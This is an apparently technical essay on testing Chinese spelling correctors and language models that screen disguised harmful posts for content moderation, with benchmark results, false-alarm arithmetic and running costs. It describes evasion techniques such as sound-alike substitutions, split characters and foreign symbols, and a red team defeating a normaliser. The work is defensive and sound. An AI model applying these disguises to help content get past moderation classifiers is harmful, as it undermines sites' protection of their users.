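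No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to attack a neural spelling corrector and a Chinese classifier together. The 2021 attack had full access to neural correctors but did not try to change a classifier's labels. The TextShield attack did, but it was tested against an older translation-style corrector and small classifiers. Neither result shows how often an attacker would defeat a pipeline built around SCOPE, Simple-CSC or C2TU.

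Recent language models restore messages much better on RiskChainBench, but this result doesn't fill the gap, because every model received the same fixed messages. Nobody revised a message after seeing that a model had restored it.

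## Testing a corrector and running it in a moderation system

A website would run a recent corrector in front of its own classifier, with its own users trying to get past both. Published tests don't cover that combination, so the site's operators have to test it themselves. They also have to decide how to use the corrected text, which doesn't have to replace the original.

### A test procedure

The test starts with a few thousand real messages, both harmful and harmless, each in several versions.

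| Version | Example | Right output | What a wrong output exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 远离赌博 | No change | Over-correction |
| Natural typo | 远离赌搏 | 远离赌博 | Weakness at ordinary spelling correction |
| Deliberate substitution | 远离堵搏 | 远离赌博 | Weakness at disguises in particular |

Every row contains the same message, so any difference in the results comes from the spelling and not from the topic. Wang and colleagues built SinoGlyphBench this way. Their main measure counts how many of the messages that a model labels correctly in the original spelling it still labels correctly after the change. The test also needs disguised versions of harmless messages, because without them a system that flags every odd spelling would get a perfect score.

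The clean set has to be large. A corrector that changes none of 300 clean texts could still have a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 changed posts in a million clean ones. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of texts tested, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean texts with no changes.

Next, the testers keep some character pairs and some target words out of the training data. This shows whether the corrector can restore unfamiliar pairs and words or has only memorised substitutions or learned a vocabulary. The testers have to divide the sentences into training and test sets before a program generates the errors. Otherwise the same sentence can appear in both sets with different errors, as happened in ECSpell. For a program with a word list, such as C2TU, they can delete some of the target words from the list.

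People should write some of the disguised test texts, to expose a corrector that has only learned the patterns of one program. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) shows how large the difference between human-written and program-generated disguises can be in English. Its rule-based normaliser removes inserted symbols, converts look-alike letters and fills in censored words before a hate-speech classifier receives the text. It raised accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points on program-generated disguises.

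Bitton and colleagues then asked members of a cybersecurity team to write texts that would get past the defence. The team relied on general knowledge for half the session and had access to the normaliser's code for the other half. On the resulting 98 texts, average accuracy was 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it, a gain of less than two texts. Many of the disguises were misspellings and symbol swaps that the rules didn't cover.

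Testers should also run every version through the classifier without correction, to see whether the corrector does more harm than good. Bitton and colleagues included disguises that their normaliser couldn't undo, to check that it didn't make them worse.

The testers then score both the restored text and the classifier's label. It also helps to run the classifier on some disguised texts that a person has restored by hand, because any errors that remain come from the classifier and not the corrector.

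Restoration errors can greatly reduce accuracy in later moderation steps. In the second half of RiskChainBench, Liu and colleagues had each model investigate the websites that the disguised messages advertised and decide whether they broke the rules. Qwen3.6 Plus judged 51.7% of the sites correctly when it started from the right site, but this fell to 19.3% when a case counted as correct only if the model had also restored the web address correctly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 62.8% and 60.8%.

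The last step is an adaptive attack, which can expose disguises that no fixed collection contains. Testers should run it once giving the attacker only what an ordinary user sees, and once adding the classifier's confidence scores, in case users find a way to get them. They should repeat both runs after any change to the corrector, the word list or the classifier.

### What to do with the corrected text

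A site can use the corrector's output in several ways, but in all of them readers see the post as its author wrote it, and only the classifier or a moderator receives the corrected copy.

The simplest way to use a corrector in a moderation system is to classify the corrected text instead of the original. A more cautious method corrects only the characters to which a detector assigns a high probability of error. The site can also classify both the original and the corrected text and act if either is classified as harmful, or it can send posts that the corrector changed to a human reviewer.

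For comparison, suppose a site receives a million harmless posts. The rates are invented, but the second is close to the 4.1% that Qiao and colleagues measured for their mixture of models on learners' essays.

- The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the posts in their original spelling, or 10,000.
- The corrector changes 4% of the posts, or 40,000.
- Of those 40,000, the classifier flags 400 before correction and 1,200 after it, including 300 that it flags both times.
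- The cautious version changes only 10,000 posts, with labels changing in the same proportions.
- A moderator takes 20 seconds to read a post.

| Arrangement | Automatic false alarms | Posts a person reads | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify the corrected text | 10,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only where an error seems certain | 10,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify both and act on either | 10,900 | 0 | 0 |
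| Send every changed post to a person | 9,600 | 40,000 | 222 |
| Send a post to a person if its two labels differ | 9,900 | 1,000 | 6 |

Acting on either version produces the most false alarms:

flagged in either = flagged in original + flagged after correction − flagged in both

10,900 = 10,000 + 10,800 − 9,900

This total cannot be lower than the 10,000 false alarms on the original posts, because every post that the classifier flagged before correction stays flagged. The same rule keeps a toxic post flagged if the classifier caught the original but the corrector then replaced a toxic word with a harmless one, as Pycorrector did in the TextShield tests.

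Whether the 900 extra false alarms are worth it depends on how many disguised posts the site receives. In the earlier invented example, restoring disguised messages gained about one correct label for every four messages. At that rate, the site would need about 3,600 disguised harmful posts per million harmless ones for the extra catches to equal the extra false alarms. Having more false alarms than extra catches might be acceptable for a gambling filter, but probably not for one that suspends accounts.

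Greater caution reduces the damage to clean text but leaves more errors in place. Qiao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of this trade-off, although they didn't use a detector threshold. They replaced the language model in their mixture with its chat version and a correction prompt, which made the mixture more reluctant to edit. On the essays, it changed 1.2% of clean sentences instead of 4.1%, and restored 66.6% of wrong characters instead of 78.3%. On passages from novels, it changed 1.5% of clean sentences instead of 9.8%, and restored 21.8% of wrong characters instead of 40.3%.

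If the million posts arrive daily, reviewing every post the corrector changes would take about 32 moderators working seven hours a day. Reviewing only the posts whose label changes after correction would take one moderator and would waste less time on repaired typos, since most corrections don't affect the label. Neither arrangement helps with a disguise that the corrector leaves untouched, because that disguise doesn't trigger a review.

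### The evidence that correction removes

Gao and colleagues also objected, in the 2018 DeepWordBug paper, that a deliberate misspelling is a sign someone may be hiding something. If an autocorrector removes the misspelling, the classifier can't tell the message from an ordinary one.

Their own data show that odd spellings can be informative. In a collection of emails, 70% of the words that their classifier didn't recognise were in spam. But because the classifier associated unknown words with spam, misspelling the words of an ordinary email was an effective way to get it labelled as spam.

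Once a corrector has restored 远离堵搏 in the running example, the classifier receives a harmless warning against gambling. The objection matters if the post is really an advert that uses the warning as cover, because the disguised spelling may have been the only suspicious thing about it. But the author could also be a charity worker who has learned that crude filters block any post containing the word for gambling.

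The site can answer Gao and colleagues' objection by storing the post as written, along with the corrected copy and a list of the edits. For 远离堵搏, the list would show that 堵 became 赌 at position 3 and 搏 became 博 at position 4. A corrector that changes the length of the text also has to record which characters it inserted or deleted. Liu and colleagues kept such a record for every disguise they generated and checked that it could be reversed exactly.

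If the system keeps the original text and a record of the corrections, a moderator can see both what the author wrote and the corrected version. The classifier can also use the record, for example by taking the number of edits as an extra input. If the system acts on a message when the classifier flags either version, it can still use a disguised spelling as a clue, provided the classifier has learned to recognise such spellings.

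However, an edit on its own is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose the million harmless posts come with 5,000 disguised harmful ones, and the corrector changes 60% of the harmful ones, as in the earlier example. It changes 3,000 harmful posts and 40,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the changed posts are harmful. Two edits inside one listed word should be better evidence than a single edit elsewhere, but a site would have to measure that on its own traffic.

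### Asking a language model directly

A site could also skip the corrector and ask a large language model whether the disguised post is harmful. The model receives the original spelling, so no evidence is lost, and it can handle split characters and other edits that change the text's length.

Wang and colleagues tested twelve models from 2025 and 2026 this way, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models labelled each post as hostile towards a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to judge without context. Across 176,916 comparisons between an original post and its disguised version, the share of harmful posts that the models missed was 6.1 percentage points higher with the disguise, and the share of other posts that they wrongly called harmful was 4.7 points higher.

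The 5.0-point fall in overall accuracy understates how unstable the labels were. The models mislabelled 24.3% of the posts they had labelled correctly in the original form. Since they had labelled about half of the originals correctly, these new errors lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The models also correctly labelled some posts they had previously got wrong, which raised accuracy by about 7 points.

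The averages also don't show the large differences between models. The next table shows how many of its correct decisions each model kept when either of the benchmark's two visual disguises was applied to the whole text.

| Model | Split characters | Symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
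| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Each figure comes from roughly 100 posts, so small differences between models mean little. The best model, though, was hardly affected by the disguises.

Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped somewhat. For GPT-5.5, the warning raised the share of decisions kept from 66.7% to 76.8% on text disguised with symbols from other scripts. The average gain across all models and levels of disguise was only 1.0 point for split characters and 1.4 points for symbols.

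Better restoration would not have fixed all the mistakes. In 27% to 39% of responses, depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues compared the texts, the model copied and restored the message well enough but still chose the wrong label. Some of those labels are debatable. Before settling their differences, two people who labelled the posts independently had an agreement score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

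This test didn't add any sound-alike substitutions, so it can't show how well the same models would judge one such as 堵搏. RiskChainBench does include them, and the best models tested on it restored almost every character. However, it tested whether models could work out the message, not whether they could label it as harmful.

The most detailed results on judging sound-alikes directly come from an older benchmark, CNTP, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains about 2,500 toxic texts for each of eight kinds of change. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, whether each text was toxic. With a Chinese prompt, the models detected between 72% and 92% of the undisguised texts but only 39% to 68% of those with sound-alike substitutions, where seven of the nine models detected less than 60%.

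The language of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o detected 49.0% of the sound-alike disguises with a Chinese prompt and 20.9% with an English one. Disguising texts with traditional characters did little to prevent detection, and with the Chinese prompt most models flagged these texts at least as often as the undisguised ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested two ways to improve detection on split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, but not on sound-alikes. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

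| Method | Split characters detected | Initials detected | Emoji detected | Normal texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of each disguise in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

At these rates, a million harmless posts would produce 27,000 false alarms with the plain prompt, 40,000 with examples in the prompt and 306,000 after fine-tuning on ten examples. One of the fine-tuned model's false alarms was a post admiring someone who runs five kilometres a day, in which the writer joked that their own legs would break.

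Putting examples in the prompt looks much safer, but the model often gave the right label for the wrong reason. It misinterpreted 73% of the split characters and 60% of the initials in the cases that Yang and colleagues checked. Its explanations would often mislead a moderator who relied on them.

A system can also combine direct judgement with correction. In Wang and colleagues' test, each response contained both a restored copy of the message and a decision, and a site could keep the whole response as its record. Nobody seems to have compared this with using a separate corrector and classifier on the same messages.

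### Running cost

Gao and colleagues complained that their autocorrector added an enormous overhead because it couldn't process texts in batches. Small neural correctors are fast enough that the overhead doesn't matter much, but large language models are about a hundred times slower. Qiao and colleagues measured the times per sentence below by running each system on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, one sentence at a time. The last column is calculated from these times.

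| System | Time per sentence | Time for a million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT corrector | 13.7 ms | 3.8 hours |
| ReLM | 14.1 ms | 3.9 hours |
| Simple-CSC with a 7-billion-parameter model | 1,276 ms | 14.8 days |
| ReLM combined with that model | 1,498 ms | 17.3 days |

A site with a million one-sentence posts a day would need 15 such processors to run Simple-CSC and 18 to run the combination. Processing many posts at once should reduce these numbers considerably. Bitton and colleagues' rules needed no graphics processor and handled about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server, or a million in 3.6 hours.

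Using a small model to select posts for the large one reduces computing time. If ReLM sends on 10% of the posts, the total falls from 17.3 days to 1.9. However, the large model never receives a disguise that the small one misses, and the worked example of 堵搏 suggested that a small tagger may miss words in which every character is wrong.

Bitton and colleagues also point out that a rule-based normaliser is easier to update than a classifier. Developers can handle a new disguise by adding one function to the normaliser, whereas retraining a classifier requires new examples, computing time and a new release. They recommend rules for changes to individual characters and retraining for changes of wording.

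### Dialect, slang and wordplay

In the example of a million harmless posts, the errors would fall more often on people who write in dialect, use slang or play with characters, because the corrector would change more of their text and the classifier would misclassify more of their posts.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough measure of this harm. When a program rewrote benign posts with split characters or foreign symbols, the models labelled 5.6 percentage points more of them as harmful, although the meaning had not changed. The researchers warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since it can have legitimate reasons such as dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography. In their prompt for disguised text, they tell the model that a disguise is not in itself a violation.

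C2TU links characters that sound alike only in regional accents, such as 男 (*nán*, "male") and 蓝 (*lán*, "blue"), which makes more harmless words match an entry on the list. Ma and colleagues found that some of its remaining errors came from applying these links too broadly.

They designed the filter to protect legitimate posts even if it misses some disguises, but they still say a person should check every text it flags if the method is used for real moderation. In the cost example, acting on either version flags 10,900 harmless posts. Reading those would take about 61 hours, or nine moderators working seven hours each, and the flagged harmful posts would add to that.

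Yang and colleagues similarly warn that false alarms can silence legitimate voices, and that others could misuse their research for excessive policing or censorship. A corrector makes such misuse easier because it works equally well for any list of words. If people disguise the name of a protest or a politician to avoid censorship, the program that restores 赌博 can restore that name too.

Human review doesn't settle every case. Agreement between Wang and colleagues' two annotators was low. Quotation, criticism of abuse and jokes without an attack are benign under their written rules. A moderator needs similar rules, and the original post, to decide whether 远离堵搏 is an advert, a warning or a pun about traffic.
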